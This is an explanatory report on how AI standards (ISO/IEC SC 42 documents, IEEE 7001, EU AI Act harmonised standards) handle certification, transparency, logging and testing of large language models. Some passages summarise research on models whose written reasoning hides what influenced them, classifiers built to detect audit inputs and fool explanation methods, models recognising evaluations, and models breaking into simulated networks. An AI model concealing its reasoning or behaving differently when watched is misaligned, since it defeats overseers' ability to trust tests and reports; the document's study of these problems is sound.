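Companies routinely buy and sell certified components. For example, the certification company TÜV SÜD has certified a safety controller made by ABB. Under the controller's manual, programmers may use one graphical programming language only up to safety integrity level (SIL) 2, and may not use loops in safety programs written in another. Engineers at the plant then combine the controller with sensors and valves, and show that the whole function meets its required SIL. The certificate saves them from examining the controller from scratch, but it is valid only under the manual's conditions.

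The history of programmable safety controllers is the best argument that standards can catch up with AI. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety functions, because they found software less transparent than the relays it replaced and worried that faults could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 later gave manufacturers a way to answer these doubts, and programmable safety controllers are now ordinary products. Their success shows that an industry can agree on what evidence to require for a new technology, but not how many accidents the standard has prevented, which would be very hard to count.

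But that agreement relied on readable code and on programming rules that kept the code simple. Engineers cannot review the millions of parameters in a large neural network this way. Restricting the network enough to make such a review possible might remove the ability that made it useful.

A narrow AI component could still get a conditional certificate. IEC 61496, a standard for equipment that protects people from machines, offers a starting point. According to TR 5469, it helps to define person detection by criteria such as how many pixels or measurements must return a value within a given tolerance, whatever the software technology. A certificate for a learned detector could list the camera, range, lighting and people in the tests, along with the highest miss rate that the results support. The buyer could then compare these conditions with those in its own factory.

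The developer of a general-purpose model cannot state such conditions in advance, because it does not know whether a customer will connect the model to a search box or a forklift. The forklift manufacturer has to specify the safety function and test the complete machine.

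## Can a standard say when an AI system is transparent?

Buyers can compare a certificate's conditions with their own factory only if the manufacturer discloses those conditions. Disclosure about a system is one of three things people call transparency, along with explanations of its outputs and records of what it did. SC 42 has a document for each of the three.

| Meaning | A question after a bank refuses a loan | Document | Status |
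|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What data did the bank train its model on? | ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of transparency | International Standard, 2025 |
| Explanation | Why did this applicant get a low score? | TS 6254, on explainability | Technical Specification, 2025 |
| Records | Which version of the model scored the application, and when? | ISO/IEC 24970, on logging | Final draft, June 2026 |

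A bank can be transparent about its AI system in one way but not in another. It might publish forty pages about its model but be unable to explain why it refused a particular applicant, or it might keep perfect logs but show them to no one outside the bank.

SC 42 defines transparency mainly as disclosure. A system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". Under the drafting rules, that wording is too vague to serve as a requirement.

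### What the taxonomy contains

ISO/IEC 12792 sorts information about an AI system into four levels. The examples below come from the contents list in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025).

| Level | Subject | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The system's relation to society and the environment | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental disclosures |
| System | The product as a whole | Intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses, risk management, logging |
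| Model | The trained component inside the product | Type of technology, features taken from the input, computing hardware, correctness |
| Dataset | The data, as an item that several systems may share | Provenance, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance |

Readers need different information depending on their role. A customer wants to know whether the system suits their situation, and an auditor wants evidence that it meets its requirements. The standard also covers workers, consumers, regulators and supply-chain partners.

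The levels are modular, so a company that builds a product on another developer's general-purpose model can refer to that developer's documentation for the model and write its own entry for the product. It can drop the developer's list of recommended uses if most of them are irrelevant to the product.

No item is compulsory for every system. The standard describes its items as "useful to consider in at least some cases" and gives several reasons for leaving one out. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may forbid naming whoever funded a dataset, and publishing the pay of data labellers may invade their privacy. An organisation may also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each item and set its own level of transparency. A company that does not want to disclose something can therefore usually find a justification in the standard.

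The taxonomy is still useful as a vocabulary. A buyer can write "everything under data provenance" into a contract, and both sides will know which heading that means. *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, Serwano's post for BSI on the draft, describes the standard as a starting point for further work. The original proposal was a little more ambitious. According to the AI Standards Hub, it allowed for annexes with a form for each kind of stakeholder, like Google's Model Cards or IBM's FactSheets, which are short standard summaries of a model or service. The published standard has an annex of about a page with example templates.

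### A credit model on paper

Suppose a lender documents the model that scores its applications for personal loans.

| Item | The lender's entry | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purposes | Personal loans of up to €20,000 | Look for larger loans in the lender's records |
| Features taken from the input | Income, debts and missed payments | Inspect the inputs to the model |
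| Correctness | Finds 70% of the borrowers who default | Repeat the test on the same data |
| Data provenance | 200,000 loans made between 2019 and 2024 | Trace a sample back to the loan files |
| Biases and limitations | No repayment data on people the lender refused | Confirm this limitation and look for others |
| Consumer needs | Refused applicants get the main reasons by letter | Read a sample of the letters |

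Anyone can check whether an entry is present, but checking its accuracy requires access to the lender's systems. If the entry gives 70% as the share of defaults the model finds, and the test data contain 500 defaults, the model should find 350 of them when the assessor repeats the test. If it finds only 260, the entry is wrong. The entry can also go out of date, since a model that found 70% of defaults among older loans may find fewer after a recession.

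The entry on limitations is harder to check. The assessor can confirm that the lender has no repayment data on refused applicants, but not that the list of limitations is complete.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) breaks the Act's transparency duties into separate checks, such as whether datasheets for the training data are accessible, whether users know they are dealing with an AI system, and whether the documentation explains technical terms. None of these checks would show that an applicant understood the lender's decision. The last comes closest, but it covers only the text. The lender could test understanding by giving its letters to 100 people and asking which change would have raised the applicant's score. If 55 answered correctly, the lender would have a measure of understanding but would still need a threshold for how many correct answers are enough.

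### Fixed forms and model descriptions

Checking whether information is present becomes a pass or fail test once someone fixes the list of required fields. An SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 25623, could set such a list for machine learning models. Its title calls it a "model description framework", which could mean either a form with compulsory fields or another vocabulary. ISO's June 2026 catalogue listed it as an approved project at an early stage.

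*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes the stricter version, in which every AI system would carry a machine-readable label, much like a nutrition label. The developer would have to report at least one fairness measure for the whole system and one for subgroups, the energy the system uses in a standard test, the energy used in the final training run, and a summary of where the data came from. Software could then reject a label with a missing field. Laws would still set the limits, and the developer would still choose which fairness measures to report.

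Governments have tried using fixed forms to describe their own systems. The Dutch standard for public registers of algorithms has four sections: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. But *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) notes that even the most developed register standards remain voluntary, so even a complete form helps little when an agency chooses not to submit it.

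### Why explanations are hard to score

TS 6254 describes methods for explaining AI systems and gives guidance on which methods suit which purposes. It leaves open how good an explanation has to be, and a very simple model is enough to show why that would be difficult to specify. Suppose the lender calculates:

Score = 500 + 4 × income − 10 × missed payments − 2 × debt

An applicant with an income of €30,000, three missed payments and a debt of €25,000 scores 540, and the lender requires 560. To explain the refusal, the lender compares the applicant with another person and works out how many points the applicant lost on each factor.

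| Compared with | Income | Missed payments | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 32, one missed payment, debt 5) | −8 | −20 | −40 | −68 |
| Average successful applicant (income 45, no missed payments, debt 15) | −60 | −30 | −20 | −110 |

Debt is the main reason in one comparison and income in the other. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, and the model does not determine which comparison the lender should use. Many popular explanation methods involve this kind of choice, usually on models too complicated to check by hand.

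An explanation is faithful if the factors it names influenced the output in the way it describes. It is useful if it helps a particular person with a particular task, such as a loan applicant who wants to know what to change or a loan officer looking for mistakes. A list of 400 weighted factors might be faithful without being useful to either of them.

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a cause and looking for it in the explanation. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave language models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's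 did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The same method can be used on newer models, which may do better or worse, but it covers only causes the tester thought of planting.

A company can also make unfaithful explanations on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues attacked two widely used explanation methods, which feed a model many altered inputs. They built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender but detected the altered inputs and used harmless factors for those. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless factors, so an assessor who relied on them could have approved a discriminatory model.

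To test usefulness, researchers have to watch people at work. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 457 American clinicians for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases, two without AI and six with it. The AI model was deliberately biased in three of those six. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted regions of the chest X-ray.

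| Help from AI | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not reliably protect the clinicians from a bad model. The last two rows differ by 2.3 points before rounding, which could easily be due to chance. This result is a problem for any standard that treats explanations as a safeguard, but it comes from one experiment with one style of explanation, and other styles might do better.

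A standard could require an experiment like this for a given use and set the minimum improvement needed to pass. The experiment would be expensive, and a developer would have to repeat it whenever the model, the explanations or the users changed much.

### Two schemes that give scores

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association separate from IEC, has published a standard with graded levels of transparency. IEEE 7001-2021 covers autonomous systems, including care robots and medical advice software. It has separate scales, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Alan Winfield and colleagues describe the draft standard in *IEEE P7001* (2021). The draft's scale for users is roughly as follows.

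| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the system works, with examples |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user |

An assessor using IEEE 7001 mainly checks whether a system has the feature required for each level. This makes the standard testable but also easy to game. A lender could add a button that produces a vague or unfaithful reason for each refusal and argue that it had reached level 3. The standard also leaves the customer, developer or regulator to decide which level a system needs. Still, a buyer could put "level 3 for users, level 4 for investigators" in a contract, and ISO/IEC 12792 has nothing as compact.

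The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check 100 yes/no indicators for each developer of foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for many uses. The indicators cover how the developer built the model (including data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. A developer earns one point for each disclosure.

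Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the drop does not mean that each company became less open by that amount.

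The index measures what a company discloses, not whether its practices are good. A developer that reveals poor working conditions for its data labellers can therefore score higher on that indicator than one that treats them well but does not disclose it. Because every indicator counts the same, a company can also collect the easiest points and withhold whatever would embarrass it most. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a figure for computing power or energy is true.

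### Logs come closest to a test

ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft when Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, described it on 5 June. DIN's project entry already calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026, though it still labels the matching European text a final draft. (JTC 21 is writing a separate logging standard for the AI Act.)

iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* contains the requirements in the draft that went to national bodies in November 2025. The system must be able to record events that help to identify risks and to monitor it in use, and its logs must represent those events accurately. Events that may trigger logging include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests, suspected attacks, signs of bias, and interventions by human overseers. The technical documentation must, where applicable, justify the criteria for choosing events, explain how accurate the timestamps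 are, and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory.

Unlike an explanation, a log can be checked against known facts, because a tester can create the events it should record. The tester could send the lender's system 1,000 invented applications, including 50 with absurd incomes, and have staff overrule the model 20 times. The log should then contain 1,000 requests, 50 unusual inputs and 20 overrides. The tester could also run the stored inputs through the stored version of the model and check whether the scores match. That works for a credit formula, but less well for a chatbot that varies its answers by design. If a system can act through other software, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that its logs must also record which tools it used, with what settings and what results.

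The threshold is also less controversial than it is for fairness, because hardly anybody would defend a log that loses 15% of the overrides.

The draft does not provide such a test because the organisation chooses which events to log according to its own risk assessment. The lender could decide that overrides carry little risk, justify leaving them out, and pass a test against its own list. Timestamps need only be as precise as is "appropriate" for the type of event. The drafters allowed this freedom because logging costs money, slows systems down and stores personal data, and because developers often learn what they should have logged only after release.

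But a committee could set the list for one use at a time. American rules for flight recorders on airliners name more than 80 things to record, with a range, accuracy and sampling rate for each. A list for credit models could be much shorter: the inputs, the score, the cut-off, the model version, the time, and any change by a member of staff. These records would give a refused applicant's lawyer information to use, though they would not make the decisions fair.

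Such records would also supply the facts for incident reports. Another early SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 25870, is to define the data elements for these reports. Common fields would help a regulator notice that three banks had reported the same fault in different words. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) already proposes 29 criteria that SC 42 could build on. A regulator would find it much harder to detect unreported incidents than to reject reports with empty fields.

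## Are there ISO/IEC tests for large language models?

ISO and IEC have not published a test for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. SC 42 has published an overview of AI testing and is drafting more specific documents, of which TS 42119-8 is the most relevant. Its proposers want to standardise how people test these models but ruled out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. Companies and government institutes already have tests with prompts and scores, and replace them much faster than SC 42 publishes documents.

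### Where the documents stand

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, published in November 2025, applies ISO and IEC's general software testing standards to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and choose test techniques to match them. The final draft, ISO (2025), covers AI systems of every type and has headings for tests of data quality and of AI models. The proposal for part 8, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, notes that part 2 gives no specific guidance on systems that people operate through written prompts.

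| Document | Subject | Project began | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI | – | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | – | Second version of the final draft, June 2026 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | April 2025 | Approved project, late August 2026 |
| TS 42119-8 | Generative systems that take and return text | September 2025 | Approved project, July 2026 |
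| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Proposed October 2024 | Committee draft, vote opened May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | Terms for generative AI | October 2023 | Vote on the draft closed November 2025, no change by June 2026 |

Part 3 stalled close to publication. SC 42 planned to publish it, under an earlier number, on 30 July 2025. In late 2025, MLCommons announced that Part 3 had reached the publication stage, but ISO still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

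TS 25568 is guidance on finding, analysing and treating the risks of generative AI. Its proposers mentioned copyright infringement and attacks through prompts, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards. They also complained that no standard defined who was responsible for what. This gap matters because one company may train a model, a second may build a chatbot on it and a third may offer the chatbot to customers. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) reports that China drafted the document with several other countries and that it addresses deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. Xinhua still called it a proposal in late November 2026.

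### Three years for a set of definitions

SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. The committee registered an amendment on generative AI on 27 October 2023, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/CD Amd 1*. In April 2024 it moved the amendment to a 36-month schedule, with a committee draft due on 26 October 2025 and publication due on 26 October 2026.

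National bodies received the committee draft in October 2024, a year early, and the vote on the next draft closed on 18 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/DAmd 1* (2025) from ISS, Serbia's national standards body. But in June 2026, ISO's catalogue showed no further progress. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 22989:2022/DAmd1:2025* (2025) gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date for the European version. SC 42 therefore probably missed the October 2026 date, although a quick publication after June is possible.

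The delay could also hold up part 8, which takes its generative AI terms from this amendment. Part 8 also builds on part 7 and on ISO/IEC 23282, which covers how to measure the accuracy of language systems. Both were unfinished in June 2026. If the drafters wait for all three documents, they can't finish part 8 until the last one is done.

### What part 8 would standardise

Part 8 covers chatbots, summarising tools, code generators and similar systems. According to the proposal, methods for testing them are fragmented, so buyers cannot easily compare results. Part 8 would set out what a test should cover, how to evaluate the answers, and how to interpret and document the results. It would contain some requirements as well as guidance.

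The proposal covers two kinds of test. In benchmarking, the tester scores the system against criteria fixed in advance. In red teaming, people or other AI models look for prompts that make the system misbehave, and adapt their attacks to its answers. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and leaves out data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data. A system could therefore do well in these tests and still have one of the weaknesses that Xinhua mentions.

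Singapore proposed part 8. According to Enterprise Singapore, the part draws on the country's AI Verify testing toolkit, on a "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models, and on a scheme for trying out AI assurance in practice. Singapore promoted the project when it hosted SC 42's plenary in April 2026, seven months after work began.

MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, contributes its experience in making benchmarks useful and keeping them relevant as models improve. It is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, and wants it to treat benchmarking as a continuing activity instead of a final check. MLCommons has an interest in the outcome because its own benchmarks become more valuable as SC 42 relies more on outside ones.

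### A prompt-based test, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining medicines.

The testers first define what counts as a dangerous answer and collect 500 questions. They could sample the questions from real conversations, which would show how the chatbot performs in ordinary use. Or they could have pharmacists write questions designed to make it fail, which would probably produce a much worse score. Both tests are legitimate, but their results are not comparable.

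Next, the testers fix the settings: the version of the model, its instructions from the pharmacy, the tools it can use, and its "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary. They also decide how often to ask each question. If the chatbot answers a certain question dangerously 1% of the time, a single try will probably miss the problem, but 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

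A grader then marks the answers. Pharmacists are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model. Suppose this grader catches 80% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The expected score is:

Flagged share = 0.80 × dangerous share + 0.02 × safe share

| Answers that are really dangerous | Answers the grader flags |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% |

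The first chatbot is six times as dangerous as the second, but its score is less than twice as high. Most of the second chatbot's flags are false alarms. The testers could discover and correct for this by having pharmacists mark a sample of the same answers.

The last step is to report the score with its uncertainty. If the marks are right and 15 of the 500 answers are dangerous, the score is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. A rival chatbot that scored 4% on a similar test might be no worse. Even 500 safe answers out of 500 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 600 dangerous answers in every 100,000, by the calculation used earlier for safety equipment.

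This interval also assumes that the 500 questions resemble those that customers will ask. It does not cover the effect of the wording, which can be large. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues gave language models the same tasks in formats that differed only in details such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points, and the median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 points. Newer models may vary less, but a difference of 7.5 points would be enough to reorder many rankings.

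### Do these tests measure what they claim?

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2025) examined the validity of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 expert reviewers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. Many were also meant to measure abstract qualities, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear or agreed definition. A model's score on such a benchmark could rise without anyone knowing what the model had become better at.

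The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues found that 170 tested only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, with fixed ways of triggering them. Another 33 searched for new examples of known kinds of risk, and two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. The makers of only 72 benchmarks explicitly described their blind spots.

Yu and colleagues also suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often such requests occur in real use:

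Calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of requests in a large collection of real conversations, and requests for sexual content made up 5.93%. By this formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper's table gives a lower frequency for sexual content, apparently because it swaps two results.) The adjustment does not account for severity.

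A standard could fix some of these problems with simple reporting requirements. Any auditor could check "the tester shall report a confidence interval" or "the tester shall list the risks that the test does not cover". If 84% of benchmarks lack statistical comparisons, such rules would change a lot of current practice, and part 8 could include them without specifying a number of prompts. Validity is harder to require, because a tester could fill in every field correctly and still have a test whose scores do not predict harm.

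### Faster test makers

Several organisations already produce the tests for large language models that SC 42 does not. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons' benchmark of the same name, which tests how well chatbots resist harmful requests in 12 categories, from hate to indiscriminate weapons. The benchmark uses 12,000 prompts that developers cannot see in advance, and automated graders. It also sets thresholds for five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". A system can get the top grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. Most of the other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system, so the same grade could mean something different after MLCommons changes the reference.

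Developers also write tests. OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and marking criteria from 262 doctors. Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it and publish the results on the day of release, but they decide which results to publish.

Government institutes work on both tests and methods. By February 2026, NIST's AI centre had opened its draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations to public comment (NIST, 2026). The centre belongs to a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The network reached a preliminary consensus on such evaluations in December 2025 and had completed its first guidance document by July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). SC 42 is therefore behind on methods as well as test questions, but it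 has a broader membership, including China and India, which are not in the network.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has also had tests become too easy for newer models. It measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", or simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model beat its small, weakly defended network for the first time. That December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

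A range that two models always beat can no longer show which of them is the better hacker, or how much better the next model is. If SC 42 had put this range into a standard when part 8 began, in September 2025, the range would have lost most of its value for ranking models before the standard came out. A regulator could still use it as a threshold test of whether a model can break into such a network. Tests of child-resistant packaging are similarly useful even though most bottles on sale pass them.

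### Who should write the questions?

MLCommons favours having ISO set broad objectives and benchmarking organisations turn them into precise measures. One argument for this is that the measures can change quickly. Another is that test questions can stay secret, whereas developers could buy a standard and read any questions printed in it.

Common reporting rules would also make outside tests easier to interpret. The institute's cyber range had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Because the institute disclosed these conditions, readers know the result does not show that the models could break into any well-guarded company. A standard could require every tester to make similar disclosures.

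However, whoever writes the test questions largely decides what counts as "safe". Suppose two laboratories test the pharmacy's chatbot and both follow part 8 exactly. One uses polite, simple questions and finds that 1% of the answers are dangerous. The other uses tricky questions and finds 12%. Both could truthfully report that they had followed the standard, and the pharmacy could advertise the first result. The comparable results promised in the proposal would require laboratories to use the same questions as well as the same method.

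Outside test makers also have interests of their own. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme to link standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 to measured performance. The programme's backers include the consultancy KPMG, as well as Google and Microsoft, which sell the kind of system it would assess.

SC 42 could avoid this by setting the tests itself. Every participating country would then have a vote on them, and a company could not choose an easier set of questions. But a set of definitions took three years, which suggests that the questions would be out of date by the time they were published. National bodies would also have to keep them secret through several rounds of comments.

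SC 42 would do better to standardise the method and the report, and to add rules for the test sets. The rules could specify who may see the questions, how often the test maker must replace them, how it must check the grader against human experts, and when it must retire a test. ISO already uses maintenance agencies for lists that change too often for a ballot. The Swiss company SIX, for example, maintains the currency codes in ISO 4217, such as EUR and USD, and can update them without a new edition of the standard. A similar agency could keep a register of approved test sets. It would need independence from the developers and a source of funding.

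### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

None of the titles in ISO's June 2026 catalogue refers to catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon, or to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. The closest are TS 8200, on controllability, and ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight. Both concern operators who monitor a system and take over when necessary, which is a different problem from a model that hid its actions from them.

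Some general documents could still be useful. A red team could follow part 7 or part 8 when testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 covers foreseeable misuse. But TS 25568 and part 7 are guidance, so a developer that never considered weapons could not fail them. Outside SC 42, AILuminate has a weapons category, and OpenAI has its own risk levels. The AI Security Institute thinks its December results support OpenAI's "critical" rating for both models' hacking abilities.

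Some test material is unsuitable for a public standard. A good test of knowledge about biological weapons, for example, needs questions and correct answers that should not be on public sale. Refusal rates are also weak evidence of safety in this area, since an attacker can try thousands of times and may need only one success.

Another difficulty with tests for loss of control is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tried to measure how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test makes a good result harder to trust, though it does not prove that the model changes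 its behaviour.

SC 42 could leave the dangerous questions to government institutes and still require developers to report whether anyone had tested for these risks and, if so, who did, with what access and for how long. That requirement would not need secret questions or an agreed limit on risk. No project in the June catalogue has such reporting as its stated subject.

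## What happens when laws rely on these standards?

ISO and IEC cannot make anyone follow a standard, but contracts, courts, trade rules and laws can attach consequences to one. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest with AI. Under its AI Act, authorities assume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal duties that the standard covers. By late October 2026, only EN 18286, on quality management, had this effect. A European committee wrote it after EU officials judged that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act.

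### How a voluntary document gains force

The simplest way to make a standard binding is through a contract. If an employer requires the vendor of its hiring tool to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a vendor that loses the certificate breaches the contract. The employer may then be able to end the contract or claim damages. Rejected applicants gain nothing from this because they are not parties to the contract.

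Standards can also affect lawsuits. A company accused of negligence may cite a standard it followed as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the other side may cite one it ignored. Courts do not have to accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few owners supplied radios at the time. Some legislatures write standards into a legal defence, as Colorado did in 2024.

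The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base compulsory product rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim. If a rule follows an international standard and serves one of the agreement's listed aims, such as health or safety, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

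Peru used the agreement to challenge an EU law that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. An international food standard also allowed the name for other species if the label made clear which they were. In 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its law on that standard. The EU had to change its law, even though the standard was voluntary for fish canners.

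A similar complaint about AI would be harder to win. The EU could argue that the AI Act protects people from particular products, and that a standard for running an organisation is a poor way to do that. It is also unclear how far the agreement, which covers goods, applies to a hiring tool that customers use over the internet. Enforcement is weak too. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can often block the ruling by appealing.

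### From a request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission told the Ombudsman. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must work out what that means for its product, and a standard should help.

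In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. The Commission lists ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It cites a finished standard in the Official Journal only if it finds that the standard fits the Act. An annex to each cited standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

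Citation shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a national authority doubts that the hiring tool's vendor has an adequate quality management system. If the vendor has followed EN 18286, the authority has to show that the system falls short of the Act. Otherwise, the vendor has to show that the system complies.

The vendor does not need a certificate to benefit from the presumption of conformity. Providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own conformity, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith's post on the draft standard. The presumption is therefore only as reliable as the vendor's own checks until an authority investigates.

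JTC 21 can also use ISO and IEC texts. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN lets European committees adopt an international standard whole or refer to it in their own standards. The Commission says European work should preferably rely on international standards, as long as they fit the Act, but it decided that the existing international standard for quality management did not fit.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 compared

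Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 looked like an obvious way to meet this requirement, since it was already on sale and companies were starting to get certificates. But in May 2024, the Commission's AI Office indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The Commission explains that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the system that Article 17 requires.

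Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compared the two standards in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation for BSI. The table combines their comparison with the ISO/IEC 42001 requirements described earlier.

| Point | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The organisation sets its own AI policy and objectives, and commits to meeting applicable requirements | Clause 3.1.19 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights |
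| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls and justifies leaving out any in Annex A | Clause 4.4 requires a strategy for complying with the Act |
| After release | Under clause 9, the organisation decides what to measure and when | Clause 9.4 covers monitoring of systems on the market, and clause 9.5 covers reports of serious incidents |

In ordinary quality management, a product is good if it meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. Under EN 18286, a fast, cheap hiring tool would be of poor quality if its unfairness broke the Act, even if the employer was delighted with it.

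The second difference, according to adamleonsmith, is that a harmonised standard cannot let a provider pick from a list of controls the way ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the legal duties behind a harmonised standard are not optional. EN 18286 also applies to a defined set of AI systems, and the provider has to keep evidence for each one.

The third difference is in what the vendor must monitor and report. Suppose an update makes the hiring tool reject nearly every applicant over 50. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a vendor that had planned to measure only speed and customer satisfaction might not notice, and an auditor would have to argue that the plan was inadequate. Under the Act, the vendor must collect data on whether the tool still complies. If the rejections broke laws that protect fundamental rights, they could count as a serious incident, which the vendor would have to report to the authorities,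 normally within 15 days.

BSI's presentation lists nothing under ISO/IEC 42001 for serious incident reporting. This slightly understates what the standard covers, because Annex A includes controls on telling users about incidents and on identifying duties to report. But an organisation can leave these controls out, and the controls do not set out the Act's reporting procedure.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still have a head start. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for leadership, planning, staff, documents and internal review. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but the claim is plausible because both standards require much the same organisational groundwork.

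The new standard is less useful to companies outside the high-risk category. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an assessor could apply about 47% of its clauses to these companies as written and another 37% after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so lose their meaning without the Act's duties.

EN 18286 is also a management standard, and it does not replace a risk management system or an assessment of the product. The vendor whose tool recommended women at 0.6 times the rate of men would have to explain how it complies with the Act's rules on bias, which is more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires. But the Act sets no maximum gap between those rates, so a limit would have to come from another standard, a regulator or a court.

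### The timetable

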